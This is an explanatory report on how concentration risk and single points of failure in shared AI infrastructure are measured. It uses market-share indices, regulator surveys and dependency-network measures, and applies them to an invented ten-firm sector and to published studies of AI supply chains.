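# Concentration risk and single points of failure in shared AI infrastructure: how they are measured and monitored

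## What shared AI infrastructure is, and what it means for it to be concentrated

Shared AI infrastructure is the set of chips, data centres, cloud platforms, models and software that many organisations share to run their AI applications. For example, an unrelated bank, hospital and online shop may all send requests to the same model in the same data centre. Concentration risk arises when many users, or many functions of one user, depend on the same supplier, site or component. Much of the vocabulary for it comes from financial regulators, who were concerned about banks' dependence on outside suppliers long before those suppliers sold AI, but most of it also applies outside banking.

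### From a request to a chip

Suppose an employee of an insurance company asks the firm's claims assistant to summarise a file. The application adds instructions to the request and sends it to a gateway, which is software that passes an application's requests to one or more AI models. The gateway forwards the request to a model provider, a company that operates a foundation model (a large pre-trained AI model on which developers build many different applications). The provider often rents computing power from a cloud platform such as Amazon Web Services (AWS) or Microsoft Azure, which runs the work on specialised chips in a data centre. The answer returns by the same path. A failure at any stage can leave the employee with the same error message.

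In real supply chains, an AI company may rent computing from a competitor. In May 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, agreed to rent the whole of Colossus 1, a data centre in Memphis, Tennessee. It planned to process requests from Claude's Pro and Max subscribers there, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic to use SpaceX’s Colossus 1 supercomputer for inference* (2026). *Colossus 1*, an entry in the research group Epoch AI's directory of data centres, lists the chips as Nvidia models owned by SpaceXAI, the AI arm of the rocket company SpaceX. SpaceXAI makes Grok, which competes with Claude.

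The rival kept its own work on a separate supercomputer, Colossus 2, according to Axios' *How Elon grew to love Anthropic* (2026). On that account, the two competitors rely on the same owner but use different facilities. Whether this counts as one dependency or two depends on the type of failure. A power cut at Colossus 1 would reduce Claude's capacity and leave Colossus 2 running, whereas the owner's bankruptcy could affect both supercomputers.

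### The five layers of the supply chain

A request path covers what one user relies on at one moment. To describe the whole industry, economists at the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks, divide it into five layers. *Unpacking the AI supply chain* (Gambacorta and Shreeti, 2025) describes each layer and how concentrated it is. The same layers appear in *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector* (2025) by the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates the work of national financial authorities.

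| Layer | What it supplies | Concentration, as Gambacorta and Shreeti describe it |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | Specialised chips, above all graphics processing units | Nvidia has over 90% of the market |
| Computing infrastructure | Mainly cloud services, and the data centres behind them | AWS, Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud have nearly three-quarters |
| Training data | Text, images, audio and video from public and private sources | Lower, but shifting towards large firms |
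| Pre-trained models | Foundation models that developers can adapt | Over 300 models, from a handful of firms |
| Applications | The products that people use | Varies by product; ChatGPT had 60% of the chatbot market in 2024 |

The layers and the request path do not match exactly. Training data is used before anyone sends a request, so a data supplier that closes today does not stop a model that finished training last year. However, a fault in the data can pass into every model trained on it. Gateways and software libraries have no layer of their own in the scheme, though a live service may be unable to run without them. *SoK* (Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI security in critical infrastructure, uses a broader definition that covers everything needed to build, deploy and operate an AI system, including the libraries that coordinate its parts and the channels that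 deliver its updates. This definition is safer for finding what could stop a service, while the five layers are more useful for comparing markets.

One company can also operate in several layers. *Global giants in the AI supply chain* (Frost, Rishabh and Shreeti, 2026) uses companies' annual filings to count the layers in which the largest listed American AI firms sold products or services. The average was about two of the five in the early 2000s and has since risen to between three and four. Other large firms supply only the hardware layer, such as TSMC, which manufactures chips, and ASML, which makes the machines for manufacturing them. A customer that buys its model and its cloud service from one integrated company depends on a single supplier for both, even though they are two entries in its accounts.

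How a firm obtains its model affects which layers it depends on from day to day. A closed model may tie the user to the vendor's infrastructure. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the learned parameters, so a firm can store a copy and run it on its own machines. The Financial Stability Board counts this as a way to reduce dependence on particular providers. The firm still has to buy chips, but a chip maker's closure would not affect it until its next purchase, whereas a cloud outage disrupts a firm that runs its model in the cloud immediately.

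### Concentration, single points of failure and common causes

A single point of failure is a component whose failure alone stops a service. Whether a service has one depends on its design. Market concentration describes how customers are spread across suppliers, and either can exist without the other.

A market in which three cloud companies have all the customers is highly concentrated. Yet any one of the three can fail without interrupting any customer's work if every customer keeps a working copy of its application with two of them and each company has room for the extra load. A small software company with one per cent of the market for login systems, by contrast, is a single point of failure for a hospital whose staff have no other way to sign in to their AI tools. Losing it would stop work with those tools as completely as losing the cloud platform would. A regulator that ranked suppliers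 by size would find the three cloud companies but might never come across the software company.

The cloud example works only if the two copies fail independently. In a common-cause failure, several components fail at once from one shared cause, such as an outage at a data centre they all use. Two competing model providers with separate owners and different models can still go down together if both rent space in the same data centre. A customer that pays for one as a backup for the other then has much less protection than it appears to have. Thapa and colleagues make the same point about security, writing that tampering with the supply chain can create "common-mode risk across otherwise independent organizations".

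The shared cause often lies with a company the customer has never dealt with. An nth-party supplier is a supplier's supplier, however far down the supply chain, with which the customer has no contract. *Enhancing Third-Party Risk Management and Oversight* (2023), the Financial Stability Board's toolkit for financial firms and their supervisors, formally defines the term. The insurer's direct supplier may be the gateway company, while the owner of the data centre is an nth party three steps away. Without a contract, the insurer has no direct right to information from that owner, including which other companies use the data centre.

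### One firm and a whole sector

The Basel Committee, which sets standards for bank supervision, defines two levels of concentration risk in its *Principles for the sound management of third-party risk* (2025). Bank-level concentration risk arises when a bank depends on one supplier or a few, directly or through nth parties, and a disruption could affect the bank's critical operations. The examples are a bank's use of several services from one supplier, services from one or more suppliers in a single region, and several suppliers that depend on the same key nth party. Systemic concentration risk arises from the same kind of dependency when a disruption could affect the banking sector or the wider financial system.

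A bank can have a serious concentration problem that poses little risk to the sector, such as when it runs its whole fraud desk on a niche supplier with no other customers. Systemic concentration can also build up when no single bank is heavily exposed. Suppose two hundred banks each use the same model for one moderately important task. Each can reasonably judge that it could manage without the model for an afternoon, but no bank's own risk register would show that an outage would affect all two hundred banks and their customers at once. Under the Basel Committee's approach, each bank manages its own concentration, and supervisors have a role in monitoring systemic concentration. The Committee also asks banks to understand how important a supplier is to the system as a whole, as far as reliable information allows.

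The Committee points out that losing several services at once can also severely damage a single firm, even when none of them is critical alone. A bank that classifies its suppliers one contract at a time will miss this risk.

A firm may sensibly choose a market-leading supplier because it judges that supplier less likely to fail than its own machine room or a mix of smaller suppliers. The Financial Stability Board (FSB) accepts this reasoning in its toolkit. But when most firms make the same choice, they can leave the sector exposed. *The Financial Stability Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (FSB, 2024) lists reliance on specialised hardware, cloud services and pre-trained models, all from highly concentrated markets, among the AI-related weaknesses that could increase systemic risk. The FSB has since proposed indicators that supervisors could collect.

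### Ways to lose a supplier

People usually picture an outage, but a supplier can disappear in other ways, and protection against one may be useless against another.

A fault is the most familiar problem. On 3 September 2026, ChatGPT, Claude and Grok had overlapping outages. Walker (2026) called this unusual in *Widespread AI outage underway*, but Xinhua (2026) noted in *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* that public information had not confirmed a common cause.

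An attack can look like a fault or show no obvious signs. Someone who tampers with a model update or a widely used library may reach every organisation that installs it, and the service may keep running but return wrong answers. Users then no longer have a supplier they can trust, even though there has been no interruption for a monitoring tool to record.

Insolvency is a slower kind of failure. *Who governs AI infrastructure when its financing fails?* (Claudia Koon Ghee Wee, 2026) compares two cases from before the present AI building boom. In October 2022 a court ordered the liquidation of UKCloud, a British company that provided cloud services to public bodies. The government put in £20 million of working capital, and by February 2023 the services had ceased and the customers had moved elsewhere. The American data-centre operator Cyxtera entered court-supervised restructuring in June 2023.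 Some of its lenders committed up to $200 million, and the company reported no interruption to service. In both cases somebody put up money to keep the service going. An AI customer may be several steps removed from the data-centre owner and its lenders, and have no say in whether anyone puts up money the next time.

A government order, such as sanctions or export controls, can also forbid a supplier to serve certain customers, even when its machines are working normally. A backup supplier under the same government may have to obey the same order.

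Finally, a supplier can decide to stop providing computing power, and the contract may allow it to. Either side of the Colossus 1 agreement can end it on 90 days' notice, according to the investment research firm PitchBook (2026), which estimated that an emergency move would cost Anthropic $3 billion to $5 billion. Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, also announced that the company reserved the right to take the computing power back if a customer's AI harmed humanity. In *Notes on the xAI/Anthropic data center deal*, the software developer Willison (2026) presumed that Musk would be the judge of that, and called the condition a new supply chain risk for Anthropic.

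These losses differ in how much warning there is and how much they affect. A fire comes without notice and destroys one site, while a supplier's insolvency, or an order against it, may come with months of notice but affect every site it runs and every layer of infrastructure in which it sells. A customer who keeps copies in two of the same supplier's data centres has prepared for a fire, but not for the supplier's insolvency or an order against it.

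### An example with ten firms

This report uses an invented sector of ten firms to compare ways of measuring concentration risk and single points of failure on the same facts. The firms are equal in size, and each runs one AI application. An application counts as critical if the firm's essential operations would suffer badly without it. At first, no firm has a backup.

| Model provider | Firms that use it | Where the model runs | Gateway | Critical applications |
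|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 (firms 1–4) | Data centre P | G | 1 (firm 1) |
| B | 3 (firms 5–7) | Data centre P | G | 3 (firms 5, 6 and 7) |
| C | 2 (firms 8–9) | Data centre Q | G | 1 (firm 8) |
| D | 1 (firm 10) | The firm's own machines | None | 0 |
| **Total** | **10** | | | **5** |

Provider A is the largest, with four of the ten firms as customers, but only one of them uses it for anything critical, while all three of B's customers use B for something critical. Firms 1 to 7 use either A or B, which compete but run in the same building. The building's owner is an nth party to all seven firms, and a fire there would be a common-cause failure of A and B. Gateway G is a single point of failure for nine applications, but a table of model providers' market shares would omit it because it sells no models. Firm 10 depends only on its own data centre, so if its machines break, its application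 stops but the other nine firms are unaffected.

Competition economists would start with the providers' market shares, and network researchers would start with the positions of P and G in the supply network. Reliability engineers look for the faults that would stop a given service. Financial supervisors ask how critical the service is and how easily a firm could replace it. Researchers who work from outage records count how often services fail together.

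## Measuring concentration by market share

Economists and competition authorities usually start with market shares. A supplier's market share is its part of a total, such as sales, customers or computing capacity. To calculate it, an analyst needs a list of suppliers and one number for each, and the largest few suppliers are often enough. Repeating the calculation a year later gives a trend. The method is the same for chips, cloud services and models, which is why Gambacorta and Shreeti could compare most layers of the AI supply chain in similar terms.

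Competition authorities adopted market-share measures because they worried that a few large suppliers could raise prices or keep rivals out, and they still use them to decide which mergers to examine closely. People who study outages use the same measures to estimate how many customers would lose service together. A supplier can have great power over prices and still rarely go offline, so assessing market power is only part of assessing the risk of a shared outage.

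### Four ways to summarise the shares

Suppose a market has n suppliers with shares s₁, s₂, … sₙ, written as fractions that add up to 1, with the largest first.

The **concentration ratio** is the combined share of the largest few suppliers. For three suppliers:

CR3 = s₁ + s₂ + s₃

The three-firm concentration ratio (CR3), the combined market share of the three largest suppliers, is easy to collect, but it is the same however those three divide that share. A CR3 of 75% could mean three suppliers with 25% each, or one with 65% and two with 5% each.

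The **Herfindahl-Hirschman index** (HHI) is the sum of all the squared shares:

HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

Squaring gives large suppliers extra weight. A supplier with 40% of the market adds 0.16 to the HHI, while one with 10% adds 0.01. The index runs from 1/n, when all n suppliers have equal shares, to 1 for a monopoly (10,000 when the shares are in per cent). It is also the probability that two customers picked at random, with replacement, use the same supplier.

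The **effective number of suppliers** is 1/HHI. An HHI of 0.25 gives 4, because four suppliers that each held a quarter of the market would have the same HHI.

The **Gini coefficient** measures how unequal the shares are. The analyst takes the difference between the shares in every pair of suppliers, adds up the differences (ignoring minus signs) and divides by n:

G = (sum of |sᵢ − sⱼ| over all pairs) / n

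The Gini coefficient is 0 when all suppliers have equal market shares and approaches 1 when one of many suppliers has nearly the whole market. It does not measure how few suppliers there are. It is 0 both for two suppliers with half the market each and for a hundred suppliers with 1% each, although the HHI is 0.5 in the first case and 0.01 in the second.

The HHI is directly related to how much the size of outages varies. Suppose every customer has one supplier, and each supplier independently has the same probability p of failing on a given day. On average, a fraction p of customers will lose service that day, however concentrated the market is, but the variance of that fraction is p(1 − p) × HHI. Under these assumptions, concentration gathers the same average amount of downtime into fewer, larger outages. This may not matter to a single firm, but it matters to a regulator who fears that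 many banks will stop on the same day. The result no longer holds if some suppliers are more reliable than others, or if two of them can fail from the same cause.

### The ten firms, layer by layer

In the invented sector, model providers A, B, C and D serve four, three, two and one of the ten firms. The HHI is therefore 0.4² + 0.3² + 0.2² + 0.1² = 0.30. The table gives the same calculation for the data centres and the gateway, counting firm 10's own machines as a separate site and its direct connection as a separate gateway.

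| Layer | Shares | Largest share | HHI | Effective number | Gini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model provider | 40%, 30%, 20%, 10% | 40% | 0.30 | 3.3 | 0.25 |
| Hosting site | 70%, 20%, 10% | 70% | 0.54 | 1.85 | 0.40 |
| Gateway | 90%, 10% | 90% | 0.82 | 1.2 | 0.40 |

An HHI for "AI in this sector" means little unless it specifies which layer it measures. The sector has more than three effective suppliers when measured by the firms' model providers, but fewer than two when measured by where the models run.

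The entire increase from 0.30 to 0.54 comes from counting A and B as one company because they share data centre P. Combining two shares a and b raises the HHI by 2ab, here 2 × 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.24. Economists use the same formula for a merger.

The Gini coefficient is less useful here. It is 0.40 for both sites and gateways, even though the leading site has 70% of the firms and the leading gateway has 90%. With only two gateways, the Gini cannot exceed 0.5, so 0.40 is close to the maximum. CR3 is no more useful. It is 90% for model providers and 100% for sites and gateways, as it must be in any market with three or fewer suppliers.

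### Counting documented relationships

Suppliers rarely publish their customer lists, so researchers have to find the links in other sources. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) used public documents such as news articles, press releases and company blogs. The researchers started from 36 "seed" organisations, chosen as major model providers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek. For each seed and each month since November 2022, their software ran Google searches that combined the organisation's name with words such as "partnership", "acquisition" or "licensing". It searched the whole web, then three business and technology news sites separately.

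A language model then read each downloaded page twice, listing pairs of organisations and classifying each relationship by type (such as investment or supply of a service) and status (such as established or proposed). For their analysis, the researchers merged different names for the same company, so that DeepMind and Alphabet both became Google. They dropped organisations with fewer than three entries and counted each relationship at most once per month. This left 4,520 organisations and 37,472 links, up to the end of October 2026.

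To test the language model's work, they drew 50 relationships at random and checked five details of each against the source by hand. All five were right in 45 cases. They could not check four sources, for instance because the page no longer existed, and one entry had the wrong status. This is good evidence that the model seldom invents relationships, but it doesn't show how many the searches missed, such as confidential contracts or deals that only non-English publications covered.

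The researchers then calculated concentration from the established links between companies, treating each company's fraction of the links as its "share".

| Part of the network | Companies | Gini | Share of the top tenth | HHI | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All links | 3,677 | 0.835 | 80.0% | 0.020 | 51.0 |
| Investment | 2,020 | 0.780 | 72.8% | 0.012 | 83.1 |
| Supply of goods and services | 1,705 | 0.831 | 79.2% | 0.025 | 39.7 |
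| Computing and hardware | 740 | 0.881 | 85.5% | 0.054 | 18.4 |
| Data | 559 | 0.764 | 71.1% | 0.026 | 38.2 |
| Models | 1,204 | 0.873 | 84.6% | 0.036 | 27.6 |

Computing and hardware are the most concentrated part on every measure, with models next among the three layers. But these are shares of documented relationships, not of revenue or use. A multibillion-dollar chip order and a small pilot project each count as one link. A company that often announces partnerships will gain share, while a supplier with one very large but unpublicized contract will hardly appear. Cen and colleagues point out that revenue-based shares would probably show more concentration. The difference may be very large. If Nvidia has over 90% of the market for graphics processing units, as Gambacorta and Shreeti found, the HHI of that market is at least 0.81, fifteen times the figure for computing and hardware in the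 table.

The choice of seeds also affects the results. The effective number for models is 27.6, below the 36 seeds, and the researchers take this as a sign both that the model supply chain is concentrated and that their coverage is fairly good. The argument is weak, because a search for 36 names will tend to make those names dominate the results however concentrated the market is. Hardware has a similar problem, since Nvidia was one of the seeds but its competitor AMD and the manufacturer TSMC were not. The ranking of the layers is plausible and agrees with economists' findings from sales figures, but the gap between 0.036 and 0.054 could partly come from the search design.

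### Two measures that move in opposite directions

Cen and colleagues also tracked the network at three-month intervals from December 2022 to June 2026. They report that the Gini coefficient, the share of the top tenth and 1/HHI all rose over the period, apart from an early dip in the first two, and conclude that concentration is increasing. But a higher 1/HHI means less concentration, so if they describe their chart correctly, that measure contradicts their conclusion.

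Both trends can be real, because new small companies make the two measures diverge. Suppose the invented sector had 100 firms in the same proportions, so that providers A to D had 40, 30, 20 and 10 customers. Ten new firms then arrive, each with its own tiny model provider.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Providers | 4 | 14 |
| Gini | 0.25 | 0.69 |
| HHI | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| Effective number | 3.3 | 4.0 |
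| A's share | 40% | 36% |
| Firms that stop if A fails | 40 | 40 |

The Gini nearly triples because adding ten very small providers makes the shares more unequal. The HHI falls because the original four have smaller shares of a larger total, and the squares of the new providers' shares are too small to offset this. An outage at A still stops the same number of firms as before.

The share of the top tenth of companies has the same weakness as the Gini, because the top tenth includes more companies when the list is longer. In the full network, it includes about 368 companies, far more than most people mean when they worry about dependence on a few suppliers.

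The number of companies in the dataset rose steadily, so the growth of this fringe could explain all three trends. Cen and colleagues suggest instead that activity among the largest companies is growing faster than the fringe. If the largest companies were growing faster than the rest, their squared shares would normally push the HHI up and 1/HHI down. Comparing the shares of the five or ten largest companies in each period would settle the question. Either way, the largest share and the number of customers it represents are more useful than the Gini for assessing outage risk.

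### Asking the customers

Regulators can get closer to measuring actual use by asking firms which suppliers they use. The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which supervise British financial firms, have done this several times. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024) reports answers from 118 firms, each of which listed its top three outside providers of cloud services, models and data. The three most common names in each category made up 73% of those listed for cloud, 44% for models and 33% for data. In the 2022 survey, the shares were 18% for models, 25% for data and somewhat above 73% for cloud.

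Part of the rise from 18% to 44% in two years may reflect the spread of a new kind of product with few suppliers, rather than customers of older products moving to the same suppliers. The 2022 survey came out shortly before ChatGPT. By 2024, foundation models accounted for 17% of the AI uses that firms reported, and only a handful of companies make the leading ones.

A CR3 also limits the HHI. If the three largest suppliers have a combined share of 44%, the effective number of suppliers must be between about 5 and 15, depending on how the three divide that share and how small the others are. If the combined share is 73%, the effective number must be between about 2 and 6. These ranges barely overlap, so in 2024 the firms' cloud suppliers were almost certainly more concentrated than their model suppliers, even though the published figures do not give each company's share.

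These are shares of mentions, and the design of the question limits them. If every firm lists three providers, a provider that all the firms use still gets only a third of the mentions. Two providers also count equally when a firm sends 95% of its requests to one and 5% to the other.

The two authorities published their fourth survey, the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), on 26 October 2026. Of its 196 respondents, 105 completed the full questionnaire. The three largest providers accounted for 79% of the cloud and computing relationships that firms reported, according to DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026). This figure is not directly comparable with the earlier 73% because it covers computing as well as cloud services. The regulators also warned that differences in respondents and scope limit direct comparisons with earlier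 years.

In the same survey, third parties supplied 39% of the AI systems that firms reported, up from 33% in 2024 and 17% in 2022 (Wraight, 2026, *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms*). Among systems that firms rated as highly material, the figure was 53%, up from 35% in 2024. These figures show growing dependence on outside suppliers, which is different from concentration because each system could come from a different supplier. But as this dependence grows, a given level of supplier concentration matters more, because more of the firms' work is exposed to it.

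Wraight also reported that ten firms ran 43% of all the systems. A survey that counts each firm once will therefore produce different provider shares from one that counts systems. If those ten firms, and no others, preferred the same provider, it would have about 5% of the firms and 43% of the systems. Counting firms is useful for estimating how many institutions an outage would reach, while counting systems, or better still the requests they handle, is useful for estimating how much automated work would stop.

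The Cambridge Judge Business School's *2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026) uses a third measure, the percentage of survey respondents that use each foundation model provider. Among respondents in the financial industry, 76% used OpenAI, 57% Google, 35% Anthropic and 15% DeepSeek. These percentages add up to more than 100 because many firms use several providers, so they can't be squared to get an HHI. Dividing each by the total would give shares of mentions, and OpenAI's share would be at most 42%. For outages, though, the original 76% is arguably more useful, since it is the proportion of firms that would notice if OpenAI's models stopped working. It doesn't show how many of them would be in serious trouble, because a firm with two providers may have a working backup.

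Market shares are useful partly because people can compare them across time and place, but only if everyone counts the same things. The Financial Stability Board surveyed its members in early 2025 and received 28 replies, covering authorities in 19 jurisdictions. Their definitions of AI varied widely, most of their reporting exercises were voluntary for firms, and many ran only occasionally. A difference between two countries' provider shares could easily come from differences in their questionnaires.

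### Shares of chips and computing capacity

A chipmaker's market share depends on how the analyst defines the market, although hardware seems easier to measure because chips are physical objects and their makers report sales. Nvidia's share of over 90% covers only graphics processing units. It excludes the AI chips that Google and Amazon design, which do the same kind of work. If, for illustration, such chips provided a third of all AI computing capacity, Nvidia would have 90% of the remaining two-thirds, or 60% of the total. Its contribution to the HHI would drop from 0.81 to 0.36 solely because the market was defined differently.

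The right market boundary depends on what a customer could switch to. A firm whose software runs only on Nvidia's chips can't fall back on Google's, so the narrow market describes its position better. A firm that only sends requests to a model provider may not care which chips the provider uses.

Shares of computing capacity also depend on whether the capacity is counted under its owner or its user. A table by owner would list the Colossus 1 data centre under SpaceXAI, while a table by user would list it under Anthropic, which rents all of it. The table by owner is more useful for studying insolvency or a decision to end the lease, and the table by user is more useful for working out whose services an outage would interrupt. The problem is much larger with cloud companies, because they rent capacity to many customers and also use some of it for their own models.

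### What a share leaves out

Market share does not measure harm. In the invented sector, provider A has the largest share, but B supports more critical applications. Nor does market share measure reliability. Suppose a monopolist is offline for one hour a year, while four equal suppliers are each offline for 40 hours, at different times. The HHI is 1 for the monopolist and 0.25 for the four suppliers, yet each of the monopolist's customers loses much less time. However, the monopolist's customers all lose service at once. Whether that is worse depends on whether customers can stand in for one another, as banks can when one bank's payment system is down and people pay from an account elsewhere.

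Common ownership causes a different error. If one parent company bought both A and B and left their names unchanged, the HHI would still be 0.30 when calculated by provider name, but 0.54 when calculated by owner. Analysts can correct this when company ownership is public, as it often is. Cen and colleagues did something similar when they put DeepMind under Google, but they note that some analysts would prefer to keep Google's divisions separate, which makes sense for faults that affect only one division.

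Shared hosting is harder to correct, because the firms may not know where their providers' models run. When one company sells in several layers, even accurate shares for each layer don't measure how much of the sector depends on it. The Financial Stability Board noted that technology companies offering both models and the infrastructure beneath them have "a high degree of control over key components". If such a company supplies cloud services to 30% of firms and models to 30%, the share of firms that depend on it could be anywhere from 30%, if the same firms buy both, to 60%, if no firm buys both. To calculate the actual figure, an analyst has to know which firms buy which services.

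Supporters of market shares can accept all this and still defend them as a first screen. When each firm has one supplier in a layer, the largest share is the maximum proportion of firms that one supplier's failure can directly stop. If the largest gateway company had 5% of the firms, no gateway failure could directly stop more than 5%, and a supervisor with a small staff could reasonably look elsewhere first. A share of 90% justifies asking the firms how an outage would affect them, but it doesn't prove that one would be disastrous, because they might have backups or not need the service that day. The figures are also easy to collect. The British regulators got theirs by asking each firm to name three suppliers of each kind.

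In the invented sector, this screen would work if the supervisor asked about all three layers. It would identify gateway G by its 90% share and data centre P by its 70% share, whereas asking only about model providers would identify only A. The ceiling applies only within the layer measured, so A's 40% share does not limit the damage from a fire at P, which would stop 70% of the firms. Firms can easily name their gateway because they have a contract with it. To find P, somebody has to ask the model providers where they run their models and notice that two of them gave the same address.

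## Measuring concentration by position in the supply network

Seven firms in the invented sector depend on data centre P, but P does not appear in a table of model providers' market shares. Network researchers would draw P as a point with arrows to model providers A and B, and then follow the arrows from A and B to the firms. They judge a supplier by how much of the network lies downstream of it and by whether the rest would stay connected without it. A company with few customers can therefore matter a great deal if everyone else buys from those customers.

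### Drawing the dependency graph

In a dependency graph, points (nodes) represent organisations or components, and arrows (edges) show which supplies which. A node's descendants are all the nodes reachable from it by following the arrows. If a relationship has no clear direction, as in a partnership, Cen and colleagues draw an arrow each way. Real networks also contain loops. For example, a cloud company may supply computing to a model developer that supplies models back to it, so neither is simply upstream of the other.

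In the ten-firm sector, arrows run from P to A and B, from data centre Q to C, from each of these providers to the firms that use it, and from gateway G to firms 1 to 9. Firm 10 uses only its own machines. The simplest test is to delete each node in turn and count the firms that lose something they need. Deleting G stops nine firms, P seven, A four and B three. Deleting C or Q stops two, and deleting firm 10's machines stops one. This test applies the same count to gateways, models and data centres, whereas market shares are calculated separately for each.

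Even in a graph this small, the analyst has to decide what an arrow means. If the arrows instead showed the route of each answer, from A to G and then from G to the firms, all nine of G's firms would be descendants of A, although only four of them use A.

### What each measure counts

The deletion test requires knowing which arrows in the graph a firm cannot do without, and public records seldom show this. Researchers therefore use measures that require only knowing how the graph is connected.

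A node's degree is its number of links. G has a degree of nine but P has only two, because the seven firms are one step further away from P.

The number of descendants includes those further steps. P has nine descendants (A, B and seven firms), as many as G.

Betweenness is a measure of how often a node lies on the shortest route between two others:

betweenness of v = sum over all pairs s, t of (shortest paths from s to t through v) / (all shortest paths from s to t)

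A has a raw betweenness score of 4, because P's only route to each of firms 1 to 4 runs through A. P and G score 0 because nothing lies upstream of them, so betweenness identifies intermediaries but can miss the original source. Dividing the raw scores by the number of pairs puts them between 0 and 1.

PageRank, which Google's founders devised to rank web pages, gives a node a high score if other high-scoring nodes point to it:

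PR(v) = (1 − d)/n + d × sum of PR(u)/out(u), over every node u with an arrow to v

Here n is the number of nodes, out(u) is the number of arrows leaving u, and d is usually 0.85. The score builds up at the nodes the arrows point to. In a supply graph these are the customers, so an analyst looking for important suppliers should reverse the arrows first.

SpringRank gives each node a height in the supply chain. It treats every arrow as a spring that is at rest when the supplier is exactly one level above the customer, and finds the heights h that strain the springs least:

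minimise the sum, over every arrow from i to j, of (hᵢ − hⱼ − 1)²

In a simple chain of three companies, the first supplier has a height of 2, its customer 1, and the last customer 0. Only the differences between heights matter, so the analyst can set zero anywhere. Loops make heights more similar, because the companies in a loop cannot all be above their customers.

Cross-community degree is the number of a node's neighbours that belong to a different group. To find the groups, Cen and colleagues used the Louvain method, which starts with each node alone and then moves nodes and merges groups while this raises a score called modularity:

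modularity = sum over groups of [L/m − (k/2m)²]

L is the number of links inside the group, k is the total degree of its members, and m is the number of links in the network. The first term is the group's share of all links, and the second is the expected share if the same nodes were linked at random.

An articulation point is a node whose removal splits the network into separate pieces. The usual procedure ignores the direction of the arrows and checks whether the remaining nodes can still reach one another. G is an articulation point because removing it separates C, Q and firms 8 and 9 from the rest. P is not one, because A and B remain connected through their firms and G, even though removing P leaves those seven firms with no model to use.

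| Node | Firms lost | Degree | Descendants | Betweenness | PageRank, arrows reversed | SpringRank height | Articulation point |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| G | 9 | 9 | 9 | 0 | 4.8 | 1 | Yes |
| P | 7 | 2 | 9 | 0 | 5.2 | 2 | No |
| A | 4 | 5 | 4 | 4 | 2.7 | 1 | No |
| B | 3 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2.3 | 1 | No |
| C | 2 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 1.9 | 1 | Yes |
| Q | 2 | 1 | 3 | 0 | 2.6 | 2 | No |

The PageRank scores are multiples of a firm's score, and the SpringRank heights are relative to the firms, which are at 0. Only the number of descendants and the reversed PageRank rank both G and P in the top two. SpringRank puts Q level with P, although Q supports two firms and P supports seven, because it measures height, not reach.

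### Which AI companies are most central

Cen and colleagues applied most of these measures to their network of documented relationships from November 2022 to October 2026. For the main ranking, they kept established ties such as supply, investment, ownership and partnership.

| Company | Degree | Betweenness | PageRank | Descendants within two steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 1,345 | 0.1632 | 0.0436 | 1,773 |
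| Nvidia | 1,163 | 0.1201 | 0.0437 | 1,817 |
| Microsoft | 1,031 | 0.1148 | 0.0339 | 1,737 |
| OpenAI | 981 | 0.0855 | 0.0508 | 1,569 |
| Anthropic | 771 | 0.0711 | 0.0409 | 1,598 |
| Amazon | 522 | 0.0403 | 0.0144 | 1,660 |

Google ranks first by degree and betweenness, OpenAI by PageRank, and Nvidia by number of descendants. Google sells models and cloud services and also invests in other AI companies, so it has links in many parts of the network and lies on many routes between them.

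OpenAI's lead probably reflects what it receives from other companies. When the researchers counted only the supply of goods and services, Nvidia had 275 links and a PageRank of 0.0111. Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, had 140 links but a higher PageRank of 0.0201. Nvidia is mostly a supplier, so its lower score is what one would expect if PageRank flows from suppliers to customers. A high PageRank would then indicate that a company draws on many important suppliers and investors and is exposed to their failures, but it would be weak evidence that others depend on the company.

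The number of descendants differs little among the large companies. Amazon has 39% as many links as Google but 94% as many descendants, because any supplier to Google or Microsoft also reaches that company's customers at the second step. Counting supply alone, Google has 1,019 descendants, Amazon 1,018 and Nvidia 1,017, so a few contracts missing from the data could reverse the order.

SpringRank gives a very different list. Among organisations with enough links to rank, the chip manufacturer TSMC comes first with a score of 1.60, followed by Groq, Crusoe, GMI Cloud, IREN and Broadcom, all suppliers of chips or infrastructure. Government and corporate buyers are at the bottom, with the United States at −0.79 and Uber at −0.65. When the researchers kept only supply links that involved models, Together AI, Amazon and Nvidia came first. These results fit the five-layer description of the industry.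 But a small cloud company can rank near TSMC just because it sells to others and the press reports few of its purchases, even if its customers could easily switch suppliers.

The list of 36 organisations from which Cen and colleagues started their searches also shaped the rankings. All fifteen companies with the highest degree are on the list or own a unit that is, but none of the six companies with the highest SpringRank scores is on it. The researchers say their choice of starting points skews every ranking. TSMC's lack of prominence on the other measures is therefore weak evidence that the industry could manage without it.

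### Communities and the companies that bridge them

The Louvain method divided the network into groups with a modularity of 0.416, but about 55% of the links ran between groups. Investment links divided more cleanly, with a modularity of 0.549. Cen and colleagues attribute this to the same investors repeatedly backing the same companies.

Some of the groups follow familiar alliances. OpenAI is in a group of 463 organisations with Microsoft, AMD, Oracle and SoftBank, and Anthropic is in one of 430 with Amazon, Salesforce and US federal agencies. Others are harder to interpret as supply chains, such as the group that contains DeepSeek, Alibaba, ByteDance, Huawei and the United States, probably because the network also counts regulation and disputes as links. An analyst studying outages would need to remove those links first.

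| Part of the network | Companies with the most neighbours in other groups |
|---|---|
| All links | Google (574), OpenAI (496), Microsoft (459) |
| Computing and hardware | Nvidia (165), AMD (48), Microsoft and Google (46 each) |
| Data | Google (67), OpenAI (40), Snowflake (35) |
| Models | OpenAI (213), Google (177), Anthropic (168) |

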